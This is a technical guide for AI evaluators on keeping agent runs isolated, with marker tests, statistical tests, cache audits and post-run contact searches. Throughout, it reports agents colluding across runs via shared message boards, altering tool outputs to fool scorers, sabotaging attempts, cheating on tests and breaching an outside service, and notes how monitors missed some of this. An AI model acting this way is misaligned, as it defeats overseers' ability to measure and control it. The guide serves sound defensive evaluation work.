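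But most tasks need less than the live internet. A snapshot lets an agent search documentation and install packages, and a private git server lets it push code. Shared services are also unrealistic, since a programmer fixing a bug doesn't normally find notes from other people trying to fix the same bug at the same time. The objection is much stronger for tasks that depend on today's news or on real websites. Testers can run those evaluations with live access, but then they can't claim the runs were isolated. Anthropic also allows for internet access, and in those cases works with the testers to determine whether it can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

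Strict setups can also break tasks without anyone noticing. In one of Hawk's settings, a lookup returns an address whether or not the host exists, and a port scan shows every port as open. With Hawk's proxy for named hosts, programs that ignore the proxy settings cannot connect. These faults matter more than ordinary bugs because agents with broken tasks started the message boards at OpenAI. Testers should therefore check each task under the exact restrictions the agent will face. Harbor's tasks include a reference solution for validating the environment. Testers can run it under the agent's network rules, but it won't reveal problems with approaches it doesn't use.

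The overhead depends mainly on which parts of the setup testers duplicate. If a private service takes 10 seconds to start, 2,000 runs in groups of 200 take about 100 seconds longer. The extra memory matters more. Processor use is less of a concern because agents spend much of their time waiting for the model. According to Harbor, when the model is behind an API, testers can usually run far more sandboxes at once than they have processors. A private mirror that is idle most of the time also adds little processor load.

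Stricter isolation sometimes uses fewer resources. Hawk's virtual machines on Amazon's cloud need 128 MiB less memory and up to one fewer processor if they have no network card and carry no network traffic. If they have no card but carry traffic to named hosts, they need about that much more instead. Across 200 simultaneous runs, the memory saved or added is 25 GiB.

Virtual machines for every run are harder to justify on a small budget, particularly if they require physical servers. They protect against agents that break out of their containers, which is a real concern for cyber evaluations. But the agents at OpenAI and UK AISI left each other messages without breaking out. For an ordinary coding evaluation, a tester who can afford only one improvement should replace the shared mirror and git server rather than the containers.

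## Testing whether one run can see another's writes

Suppose the testers of the coding evaluation have given every run its own git server and replaced the package mirror with a read-only folder. They still need to check that the setup works as designed, and reading the configuration isn't enough because the software may not enforce it. The most direct check is to have one run write something unmistakable and then look for it in everything another run can observe.

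### A marker test with scripted runs

A marker is a unique random string that one run writes. If it appears in another run's output, there is a channel between the two runs. Twenty random lower-case letters and digits are enough to rule out coincidence, since there are about 10³¹ such strings.

Scripts should replace the agents, because a script tries every operation every time, while an agent tries only what seems useful for its task. Everything else, including the harness, the network rules and the credentials, should be the same as in the evaluation. The inventory of shared resources determines what the scripts do. In Kemmerer's matrix, each M marks an operation the writer should try, and each R marks one the reader should try.

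```
for resource in inventory:
  for operation in ways_to_change(resource):      # direct and indirect
    for writer, reader in [(A, B), (B, A)]:
      for stage in ["both active", "writer ended", "after reset"]:
        for setup in ["channel opened on purpose", "real setup"]:
          build fresh runs and services
          written, unwritten = two new random strings
          status = writer.do(operation, written)
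          wait until stage is reached and delayed changes are done
          seen = reader.collect_everything()
          # a process outside both runs does the rest
          record(status, written in seen, unwritten in seen)
```

The search takes place outside both runs because the reader must not know the marker. If the reader searched for the marker itself, the marker would appear in its output whether or not the runs shared anything.

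Some operations can't carry a chosen string. A run that installs a package from a live mirror can only choose which package to install, so that choice has to serve as the marker. The writer can install five packages drawn at random from 1,000 that no task uses, which gives about 8 trillion possible selections. The reader then lists the mirror's packages, and the outside process checks the list for those five.

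The reader should list what is available before it requests anything by name. Requesting a package makes a live mirror fetch it, so a reader that requested first would produce what looks like evidence of another run's write. Every trial needs new markers for the same reason.

It is worth running the reader twice, first without hints and then with the locations the writer used, but never with the marker itself. If the reader finds the marker only on the second pass, accidental contact is unlikely but a channel exists. A randomly named folder on a shared disk could produce this result if the reader can open the folder but can't list its parent directory.

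The channel opened on purpose is a positive control, which checks that the test can detect a channel. For the git server, the testers could let both runs use one repository. At the reset stage, they can keep that repository without resetting it. The unwritten string goes through the same records as the marker but never reaches the writer, so the reader should never see it.

| Marker, channel opened on purpose | Marker, real setup | Unwritten string | Interpretation |
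|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | Absent | The runs share a channel |
| Found | Absent | Absent | The reader's script detected no channel through this operation at this stage |
| Absent | Absent | Absent | Nothing learned, because the test missed a channel known to be open |
| Absent | Found | Absent | The runs share a channel, and the control is faulty |
| Either | Either | Found | The test leaks its own strings or mixes up its records, so the testers must repair and repeat it |

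An absent marker also means little if the writer never wrote it, so the procedure records the write's status. A refusal by the service is useful evidence in itself. If the request timed out, it may or may not have taken effect, and the testers should repeat the trial. They should search for the marker whatever the status, since a service may carry out a change that it reported as failed.

With 12 resources and about five operations for each, the procedure takes 720 trials, or one day on one machine at two minutes per trial. The wait may be longer if a change spreads slowly, as when a script copies error messages to the git server every night.

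LatticeFlow AI's *Session Isolation (Claude Managed Agent)* is a ready-made marker test for agents on Anthropic's platform. The agent writes a unique string to a file in one session and tries to read the file in the next. The test confirms from the tool's output that the write succeeded. A separate check gives the agent a secret in one session and asks about it in the next. Confirming the write is good practice, but the test covers only one file path in one direction, and it runs the sessions one after the other. The file check would probably have missed the messages between OpenAI's agents in July, because they went through a package repository.

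### How unique values expose faults in databases

Database testers have used unique values in this way for years. The documentation for a database that handles many transactions at once specifies how much they can interfere with each other. *Elle* (Kingsbury and Alvaro, 2020) presents a tool that checks from outside whether the database keeps to those limits. The tool sends random transactions from many clients and gives every write a unique value, so any value a client reads identifies the transaction that wrote it.

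Elle works best when each write appends its value to a list. A read that returns [1, 2, 3] then shows which three writes happened and in what order. If each write replaces the old value instead, it erases the evidence of the previous write. In a marker test, 200 runs that overwrite the same file would likewise leave only the last marker for the reader, so each run should append to the file or use its own file name.

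Kingsbury and Alvaro tested four databases and found isolation violations in all of them. A feature that automatically retried conflicting transactions caused the violations in TiDB. Turning it off revealed a second retry feature, which was undocumented and also on by default. In YugabyteDB, violations appeared when a coordinating server crashed, paused or became unreachable. Testers of agent evaluations should therefore repeat the marker test during failures, for example after killing a run halfway or restarting a service.

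The paper proves that Elle is sound, meaning that under stated conditions every violation it reports really occurred. It proves that Elle is complete, meaning that it finds every violation, only in special cases. Marker tests are limited in a similar way, because finding a marker in the wrong run proves that a channel exists between the runs, but not finding one is much weaker evidence that no channel exists.

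### The difference test

A marker test can also miss a channel that carries no text. If one run fills the log collector's disk, another run may get an error, but the error won't contain the random marker. The difference test, which follows directly from the definition of isolation, covers such cases. The reader does exactly the same things every time while only the writer's behaviour varies, and the testers compare everything the reader observes.

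*KIT* (Liu, Gong and Fonseca, 2023) applied this idea to the part of the Linux kernel that separates containers. Starting from a saved virtual machine state, the tool runs one program in a sender container, then runs another in a receiver container and records the results of the receiver's system calls. It then restores the saved state and runs the receiver's program alone, recording the results again. A difference between the two records suggests that the sender affected the receiver.

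The tool found nine bugs in Linux 5.13. In one, opening a network connection in the first container raised a counter that the second could read. In another, after the first container reserved a network label, the second could no longer send data with a label it hadn't registered. Searching for a marker would have missed both bugs.

Many results differ between executions even without interference, so Liu and colleagues also reran the receiver at different times and ignored any result that varied on its own. This cut 15,353 apparent differences to 891, but it also meant the tool couldn't detect interference in results that vary anyway. It missed two of the seven known bugs they tried it on, one of them for this reason.

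A permutation test avoids discarding noisy results. It asks whether the results vary more between the two conditions than chance would explain. For the coding evaluation, the procedure could be:

1. Choose in advance what to record, for example every output, error and delay.
2. Put ten repeats with an active writer and ten with an idle writer in random order.
3. Before each repeat, rebuild the runs and the services they use.
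4. Calculate the difference between the two groups of results.
5. Shuffle the labels "active" and "idle" many times, and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

If the writer has no effect on the reader, the labels are arbitrary and the real grouping should look like any other. With $m$ random shuffles, of which $b$ give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

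$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

Suppose the reader always installs the same package. When the writer is idle, five installations take 6.1, 5.8, 6.4, 6.0 and 6.2 seconds. When the writer has already installed the package, they take 1.9, 2.2, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.1 seconds. There are 252 ways to divide ten times into two groups of five. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a difference in means of about 4 seconds, so the exact p-value is 2/252, or about 0.8%.

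For text, the testers need some other measure of difference. They could count how often two outputs from different groups disagree, then subtract how often two outputs from the same group disagree. A model's random word choices would affect both counts, but a package that appears only when the writer is active would raise the count for different groups.

Rebuilding the services between repeats is important here because it removes the package from the mirror. If the mirror kept the package after the first active repeat, all later idle repeats would be fast too. The difference between active and idle repeats would nearly disappear, and a wide-open channel would pass the test.

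An active writer can also slow the reader just by using processor time. A third group of repeats, in which the writer is equally busy but accesses nothing outside its own container, shows how much of any delay comes from load alone.

The more things the testers compare, the more false alarms they get. With 100 separate comparisons and a threshold of 5%, about five would look significant by chance. Dividing the threshold by 100 corrects for this but requires more repeats. With seven repeats in each group, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.058%, just above the corrected threshold of 0.05%, so each group needs at least eight.

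Once the testers confirm a difference, they have to find its cause. Liu and colleagues removed the sender's operations one at a time and noted when the difference disappeared. This method works equally well for a scripted run.

### Audits of prompt caches

Prompt caches are a hard case for the difference test because the provider controls them, responses are noisy and the only effect may be a small change in speed. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. In one condition, a first user sent a long random prompt, then a second user sent a prompt with the same first 95%. In the other, a user sent a new random prompt. If the two users shared a cache, the second user should get faster responses in the first condition.

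The researchers collected 250 timings for each condition in random order and compared the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between them. They called a difference significant only if p was below one in 100 million. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers. At least five providers later made changes.

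As a control, the audit first tested whether a user could benefit from their own earlier prompt, and tested separate users only if this worked. For two chat models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, it found sharing within an organisation but not between organisations, which matched both companies' documentation.

It also shows how a test can miss a channel. For OpenAI's embedding model and Microsoft's version of it, the difference became significant only when the first user sent each prompt 25 times. Gu and colleagues suggest that these services may have had several servers with separate caches, so a single write often reached a server the second user never contacted. The researchers could not detect DeepSeek's cache from response times. They knew they had hit it only because DeepSeek's responses stated how much of a prompt came from a cache.

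A follow-up, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), examined what happens when customers reach a provider through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many model providers. Fahey found no sharing between separate accounts at any of three providers when he accessed them directly, but he found sharing at all three through the gateway, which used its own credentials for all its customers. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys to the gateway. Testers who give each run its own gateway account may therefore still have all their runs in one account at the provider, so they should test the route the runs will use.

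The signals in Fahey's tests often disagreed. Through the gateway, the provider Groq reported a cached prompt in every cross-account trial that returned a count, but the timing difference wasn't significant. With direct access and a single account, Groq's cached responses were slower on average. A test only for faster responses would miss this slowdown, so it is better to check for both faster and slower responses and to record everything the service returns.

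At OpenAI, 12 of the 250 cross-account requests through the gateway (4.8%) hit the cache. Fahey had decided to count the metadata as positive only if more than half of the requests hit, but he rightly reported this leak anyway, because random prompts should never match by chance. In a marker test too, a single genuine hit is enough to show a leak, and a threshold only hides intermittent channels. If each trial has a 4.8% chance of a hit, 20 trials would miss the leak 37% of the time.

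### What zero detections can rule out

Suppose a test detects nothing in $n$ independent trials. If each trial had a chance $p$ of detecting a leak, the chance of no detections would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The bound is about 1% for 300 trials and about 0.1% for 3,000. It applies to the rate of detected leaks, so if the test detects only half of the leaks that occur, the bound on the rate of all leaks is twice as high.

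The coding evaluation has 200 simultaneous runs, which form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, so even a 0.1% leak rate would mean about 20 leaking pairs. If each trial picks a pair at random and tests both directions, 3,000 clean trials can't rule out that many, and 300 can't rule out about 199. One leaking pair could compromise two results, or more if either run can pass on what it finds.

Testing every pair is better than sampling pairs. The testers can start all 200 scripted runs together, have each write its own marker, and search each run's output for the other 199 markers. One round then tests all 19,900 pairs in both directions. These are not 19,900 independent trials, because all the pairs use the same services in the same hour, so putting 19,900 into the formula would give a bound of 0.015%, which is lower than the test can justify.

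### Why coverage matters more than repetition

Most channels are open to every pair of runs or to none, because identical containers have the same permissions on the same services. If any run can create a folder in the package cache, the first trial that attempts it will reveal the channel. But if the script attempts only uploads, 3,000 trials will find nothing, and the formula will give a leak rate below 0.1% even though every pair is connected.

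OpenAI's agents built their July board from such folders. An extra hour of testing is usually better spent on another operation than on more repeats of the same one.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues support the same conclusion. One version of their tool looked for pairs of programs in which one changed a piece of kernel memory that the other read, then ran one example of each kind of pair. It found all nine bugs with 1.13 million test cases, while random pairing found only five with 8.66 million. Random pairing still has some value, because an optimisation in the kernel's normal configuration hid one of those five bugs from the memory analysis.

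Repeating a test helps when a channel opens only some of the time, like the intermittent cache in Fahey's tests. Other channels exist only between certain pairs of runs, and testers can often work out which pairs. Suppose the 200 runs occupy ten machines, 20 on each. If each machine has a folder that all its containers can write to, those folders connect only 1,900 of the 19,900 possible pairs. Testing 30 random pairs would have a 5% chance of missing all of the connected ones, while testing one pair on the same machine would find the channel.

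If only one of the ten machines has the faulty folder, only 190 pairs of runs can leak, and 300 random trials would miss all of them about 6% of the time. The round with all 200 runs would find the leak immediately, provided the script writes to that folder.

### Finding writes that nobody listed

Testers can look for unlisted operations by saving a service's complete state, letting a run use the service, and comparing its new state with the saved one. If the run created a folder in the cache, the comparison shows the folder even if the testers hadn't thought to list folder creation.

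*Reliable Testing* (Gyori, Shi and colleagues, 2015) applies this approach to ordinary software tests, which often share memory and files. Its tool, PolDet, compares the shared state before and after each test. Across 26 projects with 6,105 tests, PolDet reported 324 tests that had changed the shared state, and the researchers judged that 194 of these could easily affect other tests. The tests took about 4.5 times as long to run with PolDet.

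The main advantage of this method is that it can detect a write even if no other test reads the changed state. In Hadoop, a large data-processing system, one test changed a shared setting without restoring it. At first no other test read the setting, so reordering the tests would not have exposed the problem. Developers later added a test that depended on it, and that test began to fail intermittently after a new version of Java changed the order in which tests ran. PolDet could have flagged the first test as soon as developers added it.

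In an agent evaluation, testers can compare a service's state before and after a scripted run, and do the same for a pilot run with a real agent. They will find many harmless changes, such as new lines in a private log, and will have to check which changes another run could observe. The method works only for services whose state they can copy, which excludes the model API and outside websites. PolDet covered memory and files but not databases or network services.

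Changing the order of runs can reveal effects that show up only in the score. Lam, Oei and colleagues (2019), in *iDFlakies*, reran the tests of 683 Java projects in different orders and found 422 tests that sometimes passed and sometimes failed on the same code. Of these, 50.5% depended on the order. Repeating the original order can't detect order-dependent tests, because each test always runs after the same ones.

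The testers of the coding evaluation could use reference solutions in place of the Java tests. Each solution should get the same score whether it runs first, last or alone. If a solution fails in one order, Lam and colleagues recommend running that order again, since the failure may have had another cause, such as a timeout. They found that a single rerun could still mislead, because their tool first classified 29 tests as order-dependent and then reclassified them in later rounds. This method would catch a reused grader that keeps a broken file from an earlier submission, which the marker test could miss because the file is never visible to any run.

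### Letting the evaluated model look for a channel

The evaluated model may think of routes that no script tries, so Anthropic advises its outside testers to let the model examine the sandbox before the evaluation. The model first analyses the configuration for weaknesses without acting on them. The testers then ask it to try to escape, under close human supervision, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. The sandbox should have no internet access during the attempt and should ideally be inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends doing this at length because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs.

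Starting with the static review makes sense because it carries little risk and lets the testers fix any mistakes it reveals before the model tries anything. The second sandbox is important because "stop and report" is only an instruction, and a model that has just shown it can get out may not follow it.

Anthropic designed this procedure for containment, but testers can adapt it to test isolation between runs. They build a disposable copy of the environment with two runs in it, give the model in one run a marker, and ask it to get the marker to the other run. A process outside both runs then checks whether the marker arrived, so the result does not depend on the model's report, which could be mistaken or dishonest.

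If the marker arrives, the runs are not isolated. If it doesn't, the testers know only that this model failed to find a usable route with the prompt, tools and time it had. Twenty independent failures are still consistent with a 14% chance of success per attempt, which would mean about 280 successes in 2,000 runs. The evaluation may also give agents more time than the trial did. A test with a single agent doesn't show what agents could achieve by sharing information, as OpenAI's agents did.

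A model can also fail because it didn't really try. It may refuse the task or give up early, which the testers can see in the transcript, or it may hold back deliberately, which is much harder to detect. The testers can use a positive control here too, by planting a known weakness in another copy of the environment and measuring how often the model finds it. If it rarely does, its failures in the real setup are almost useless as evidence. If it usually does, they are stronger evidence, but only about weaknesses roughly as easy to find as the planted one.

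Whatever the outcome, the testers should destroy the copy and any credentials and storage it used. Otherwise a note that the model left while looking for a channel could still be there when the first run of the actual evaluation starts.

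## Checking finished runs for contact and correcting the scores

Tests before an evaluation cover only the operations that the scripts or the trial model tried. Across 2,000 runs, agents will try others, so testers should also check afterwards whether any run had contact with another. How well this works depends mostly on what they recorded during the runs. For example, if nobody logged which runs read a file, later analysis can't determine that with certainty.

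### Records that agents cannot change

A transcript can be wrong even if the harness stores it safely outside the sandbox, because an agent that controls its sandbox may also control what the sandbox returns. METR found altered tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined from OpenAI's July incident, or about 7%. All of the altered calls were small tests and easy to notice. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people.

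The true share is probably higher than 7%, because METR's AI classifier missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board, and more skilful alterations would have been harder to find. METR argues that if agents had managed large, well-hidden alterations, it would also have seen some medium-sized ones. This is plausible but hard to check from the same transcripts.

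OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, since METR's transcripts came from OpenAI. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use other records, or if OpenAI meant only that no agent had edited a stored log. METR also found no case in which an agent changed earlier entries in the transcripts themselves, though it saw agents edit logs inside their containers. Neither report explains the difference, so testers shouldn't assume that a transcript is accurate just because agents couldn't edit the file.

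Records made by the shared services and the network are better evidence, because an agent that controls its own sandbox still can't change them. For the coding evaluation, the testers could keep the following:

| Record | Who keeps it | What it adds to the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Every request to a shared service, with the run, time, object and result | The service, which sends each entry at once to storage it cannot edit | Which run read what another run wrote |
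| Every network connection from a sandbox | A proxy or firewall outside the sandbox | Use of services that nobody listed |
| Each run's host, group, retries and start and end times, and the time of each tool call | The harness | Which runs overlapped, and in what order things happened |
| The full state of each service before and after the evaluation | The testers | Changes that the request log doesn't show |
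| Each submission and the grader's output | The grader | Identical work from different runs |

Testers often log writes but not reads. A write leaves behind an object they can find later, but a read usually leaves only a log entry. Without that entry, they may know that a run left a note but not which runs' scores it affected.

The service should not keep the only copy of its log. METR later studied a copy of the main message board from July 20, but agents had gained administrator access by July 19 and could have changed or deleted messages. METR thinks this is unlikely but can't rule it out.

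Each entry also has to identify the run. Account names couldn't do this at OpenAI because many runs shared a credential. Giving each run its own credential solves this, and so does giving each sandbox its own network address, if the agent can't change it.

Recording the time of each action during a run is much easier than reconstructing it later. METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Some containers also reset during their runs, which removed recent activity from the transcripts. METR estimates that 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board was lost this way. A harness should therefore add to the transcript throughout the run and never roll it back, even if the container resets.

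### How METR audited the July runs

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked mainly from a copy of the messages and files on the main board and a set of transcripts. They could estimate how many transcripts they were missing by tracing messages from the board back to the transcripts.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the attack on Hugging Face. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the run each came from. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of them to a run in its set. OpenAI later traced six, then repeated the check on about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. After allowing for missed matches, it estimated the set's coverage at roughly 30%.

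For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search that selected every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 mentioning the place in the repository where agents posted their messages. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR sampled another 100 messages and had an AI agent search the transcripts for each one. The agent found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases and probably identified the right run in six more. It could not trace the remaining message.

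METR concluded that the runs in its set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. Its sample of 100 messages supports these figures only roughly. Of those messages, 99 were traced to a run and 93 to an exact action, so the lower bounds at 95% confidence are about 95% and 87%. Tracing 1,000 messages would have given tighter bounds.

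Testers of the coding evaluation could do the same with 100 objects from the git server. This is useful because the sample comes from the service and not from the transcripts the testers are checking. But it misses runs that read messages without writing any, and contact that took place elsewhere, such as in the other parts of the repository and the outside services that some agents used. METR believes these other channels carried only a small minority of the communication.

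Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so METR had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in API credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that METR didn't notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about.

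The readers were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR saw no specific sign that they lied but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Using a different developer's model for part of the reading would reduce this risk but would raise confidentiality problems. An easier precaution is to plant a few transcripts with known contact among the real ones and count how many the readers report.

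### What scans and monitors missed

METR found the gap in its first set by comparing it with a second source. Anthropic's first scan had no such check. It used an AI agent to find the evaluation transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent missed a whole set of them. Anthropic discovered the missing transcripts in August only because it was assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained the company's fourth incident.

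A reviewer can't find contact in a transcript left out of the review, so the harness should list every run it starts. The testers should then confirm that each run has a transcript and that a person or program has examined it. For the coding evaluation, they should account for all 2,000 runs, plus any that crashed or that the harness repeated.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is fairly strong evidence about serious break-ins but weak evidence about contact between runs, because two runs that communicate through an internal package mirror may never use a public address.

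Monitors that rely on an agent's reasoning can also fail. Anthropic tested whether one of its offline monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, apparently because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if that model had not stated in its reasoning that it had caused harm. Testers who look for contact should therefore run a monitor both with and without the reasoning, and follow up on anything it flags in either run.

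OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. It doesn't give a false alarm rate or explain how it tested this. The claim also doesn't cover the earlier contact between the agents. OpenAI dates the first write on the July board to 16:01 on July 8 and the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data to 04:38 on July 11. An alarm a day before the breach could therefore have come 36 hours after the first write, when dozens of agents were already exchanging messages.

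OpenAI's staff recognised the message board in June but didn't stop the evaluation. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is probably a bigger improvement than the earlier warning, because a warning is useful only if someone acts on it. An outside review of the monitoring as it stood by July 21 found gaps that OpenAI says it has since fixed in its production safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

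### Searching for contact that nobody suspects

METR knew where the main board was and could search for its location. Testers who don't know whether there was any contact need broader searches, and the most direct one uses the service logs:

```
for each read in the service logs:
    creator = the run that created or last changed the object
    if creator exists and creator is not the reading run:
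        report(creator, reading run, object, time)
```

The search counts a listing as a read of everything it shows. If the testers loaded the service in advance and no run can write to it, the search should report nothing. On a shared live mirror, it will report thousands of ordinary installations, which count as accidental contact even if they did no harm. The search misses contact that involves no stored object, such as when one run delays another or fills the disk.

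Testers can search the transcripts for rare strings that appear in more than one run. They first remove any text that is also in the prompts, task files or installed packages. They then look for long strings that an agent in one run wrote and an agent in another run later received in a tool's output. Copies of the same model often invent the same file names and comments, so a string that both agents wrote themselves may be a coincidence. If the second agent received the string before ever writing it, the string probably came from somewhere both runs could reach.

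This comparison should also include search queries, because some websites publish them. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic has observed repeated evaluation runs leaving pieces of their searches in web addresses. An address that contains another run's query is one of these rare strings.

Searching transcripts for references to other agents, other runs or messages from strangers also helps. OpenAI's agents often wrote excitedly in their reasoning when they found the board, so a crude keyword search would have caught many of them. Agents also speculate about other agents that don't exist, so a mention is a reason to read the transcript but doesn't prove contact. The wording of the search also matters. METR ran one AI-assisted search for communication outside the main board, but another of the channels turned up only in a search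 for agents that were trying to delete messages.

Finally, the scores may show signs of contact that the text does not. If runs leave useful work behind, later attempts at a task should succeed more often than earlier ones. Suppose the harness starts the four attempts at each task at random times, and the earliest attempts succeed 50% of the time while the latest succeed 60% of the time. With 500 tasks, the standard error of this difference is about 3 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A change in the model API or a lighter load in the evening still could. Testers can also compare scores between hosts, though a large difference may come from either a shared folder or a slow machine.

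### A test for interference based on random groups

If the harness assigns runs to groups at random, the testers can separate the effect of a run's neighbours from the effect of its machine. Statisticians developed the method for experiments in which one person's treatment may affect another person, for example through an infection or a rumour. *A General Method for Detecting Interference Between Units in Randomized Experiments* (Aronow, 2012) proposes holding some people's treatments fixed and testing whether their outcomes depend on everyone else's treatments. *Exact p-Values for Network Interference* (Athey, Eckles and Imbens, 2018) extends the idea to people connected in a network and calls the people whose outcomes the test uses "focal" units.

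For the coding evaluation, suppose the harness divides the 2,000 runs at random into 100 groups of 20, each with its own copies of the services. The neighbours most likely to cause trouble are those with tasks that no earlier model has solved, since such tasks dominated the message board at OpenAI. The test could then work as follows:

1. Before looking at any results, choose ten focal runs at random in each group.
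2. For each group, count how many of the other ten runs had one of the unsolved tasks.
3. Calculate the correlation between this count and the number of focal runs that succeeded.
4. Shuffle the non-focal runs among the groups, leaving the focal runs and their results in place, and calculate the correlation again.
5. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times and count how often the correlation is at least as strong as the real one.

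If the runs do not affect one another, the focal runs would have had the same results with any neighbours. Every shuffle is then as likely as the real assignment, and the count in step 5 gives a valid p-value. A slow machine doesn't cause a false alarm, because its focal runs stay on it in every shuffle. This is the main advantage over checking whether some groups have unusually high or low scores.

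A small p-value shows that neighbours affect a run, but not how. A run with an impossible task may leave notes, or it may work longer and take up processor time. Reviewers can often tell which happened from the service logs. A large p-value means little if the effect is small or unrelated to unsolved tasks. The test also fails completely if all 100 groups share one git server, because a note from any group can then reach every focal run.

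A similar test could look for shared answers by checking whether an attempt succeeds more often when another attempt at the same task is in its group. With random groups, this test would have little power, since only about 28 of the 3,000 same-task pairs would share a group. In a pilot, the testers could instead choose 250 tasks at random, keep all four attempts at each in one group, and spread the attempts at the other 250 tasks over different groups. If the attempts kept together succeed more often, they are probably helping one another.

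### How contact changes the error bars

Suppose the coding evaluation gives a score of 50%. If each run is an independent coin toss, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{2000}}\approx 1.1\text{ percentage points}.$$

If runs in the same group tend to succeed or fail together, 2,000 runs contain less information than this assumes. With $m$ runs per group and a correlation $\rho$ between the results of any two runs in a group, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

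$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+19\times0.1=2.9.$$

The 2,000 runs then give about as much precision as 2,000 / 2.9 ≈ 690 independent runs, and the standard error rises to 1.1 × √2.9 ≈ 1.9 points. The 95% confidence interval widens from about ±2.2 to ±3.7 points, which is wide enough to miss a real 3-point difference between two models.

Testers can estimate the correlation $\rho$ from how much scores vary between groups. At a 50% success rate, the scores of groups of 20 runs would have a standard deviation of about 11 points if the runs were independent, and about 19 if $\rho$ were 0.1. With 100 groups, it is easy to tell these apart. The extra variation could come from contact or from something else the runs share, such as a slow machine that makes them fail together, but the error bars have to be wider in either case.

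Each group must include all the runs that could have affected one another. If 200 runs share a server, the same correlation gives a design effect of 20.9 and an effective sample of 96. If all 2,000 share it, the effective sample is about 10, and the testers have no second group to use in estimating the correlation. Calculating the error bars by task or by machine would then make the score look far more precise than it is.

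### Why wider error bars don't remove bias

The design effect corrects for runs that vary together around the right average, but it doesn't help if contact has moved the average. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 runs find a correct answer that another run left behind, and half of those 200 would have failed without it. The expected score rises from 50% to 55%. Even with the wider error bars, the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 59%, which excludes the correct value of 50%. Adding more runs under the same conditions would narrow the interval but leave it centered around 55%.

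Contact can also lower the score. Some of OpenAI's agents ruined their own attempts so that they could get information for others, and a wrong answer can spread as easily as a right one. Testers therefore can't assume that a contaminated score is an upper bound on the score without contact.

Discarding the affected runs often introduces a new bias, because agents with hard tasks are more likely to seek contact. Suppose 400 of 2,000 runs have hard tasks and succeed 10% of the time, while the other 1,600 succeed 60% of the time, for an overall score of 50%. If 200 of the hard runs make contact and the testers drop them, the expected score of the remaining 1,800 is 54.4%. Discarding whole groups makes more sense if the harness assigned runs to groups at random and contact could not pass between groups. Even then, groups with more hard tasks are more likely to be dropped, so the testers should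 compare the tasks they removed with those they kept.

Rerunning is usually better, once the testers have closed the channel and saved a copy of the old service as evidence. They should rerun all four attempts at an affected task, not just the attempts that made contact. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task and looks for other runs' notes only when it fails. If the testers repeat only the attempts that made contact, all of which failed, half of them will now succeed, and the task's expected score will be 75% instead of 50%. If contact may have spread through the group, they should rerun the whole group.

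Anthropic corrected two scores differently in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, after an improved check found more unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. For the single-agent score, it marked three more solutions wrong without rerunning the problems, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent score, it blocked the leaked pages and reran 11 problems. Eight were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the multi-agent score nearly four times as much. These corrections were for unintended solutions in general, not specifically for contact between runs, but the same choice applies to contact. Marking runs wrong is quick and reasonable when few are affected, but too harsh when agents would often have succeeded anyway.

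When testers can't rerun the evaluation, they should report the affected runs separately and show how the score changes with the way those runs are counted. If 200 of the 2,000 runs had contact and nobody knows how they would have done alone, counting them all as failures and then all as successes gives a range of 10 percentage points. That range is valid only if the search for contact found every affected run.

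Sometimes the range of possible scores is too wide for any single number to be useful. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. Estimates of how long a task the model could complete ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and METR considered none of them reliable. Those runs cheated individually, but contact between runs can also leave testers without a reliable score. Testers can still publish the connected agents' result as a group result, stating how many agents there were and what they shared, as long as nobody compares it with the scores of models that worked alone.

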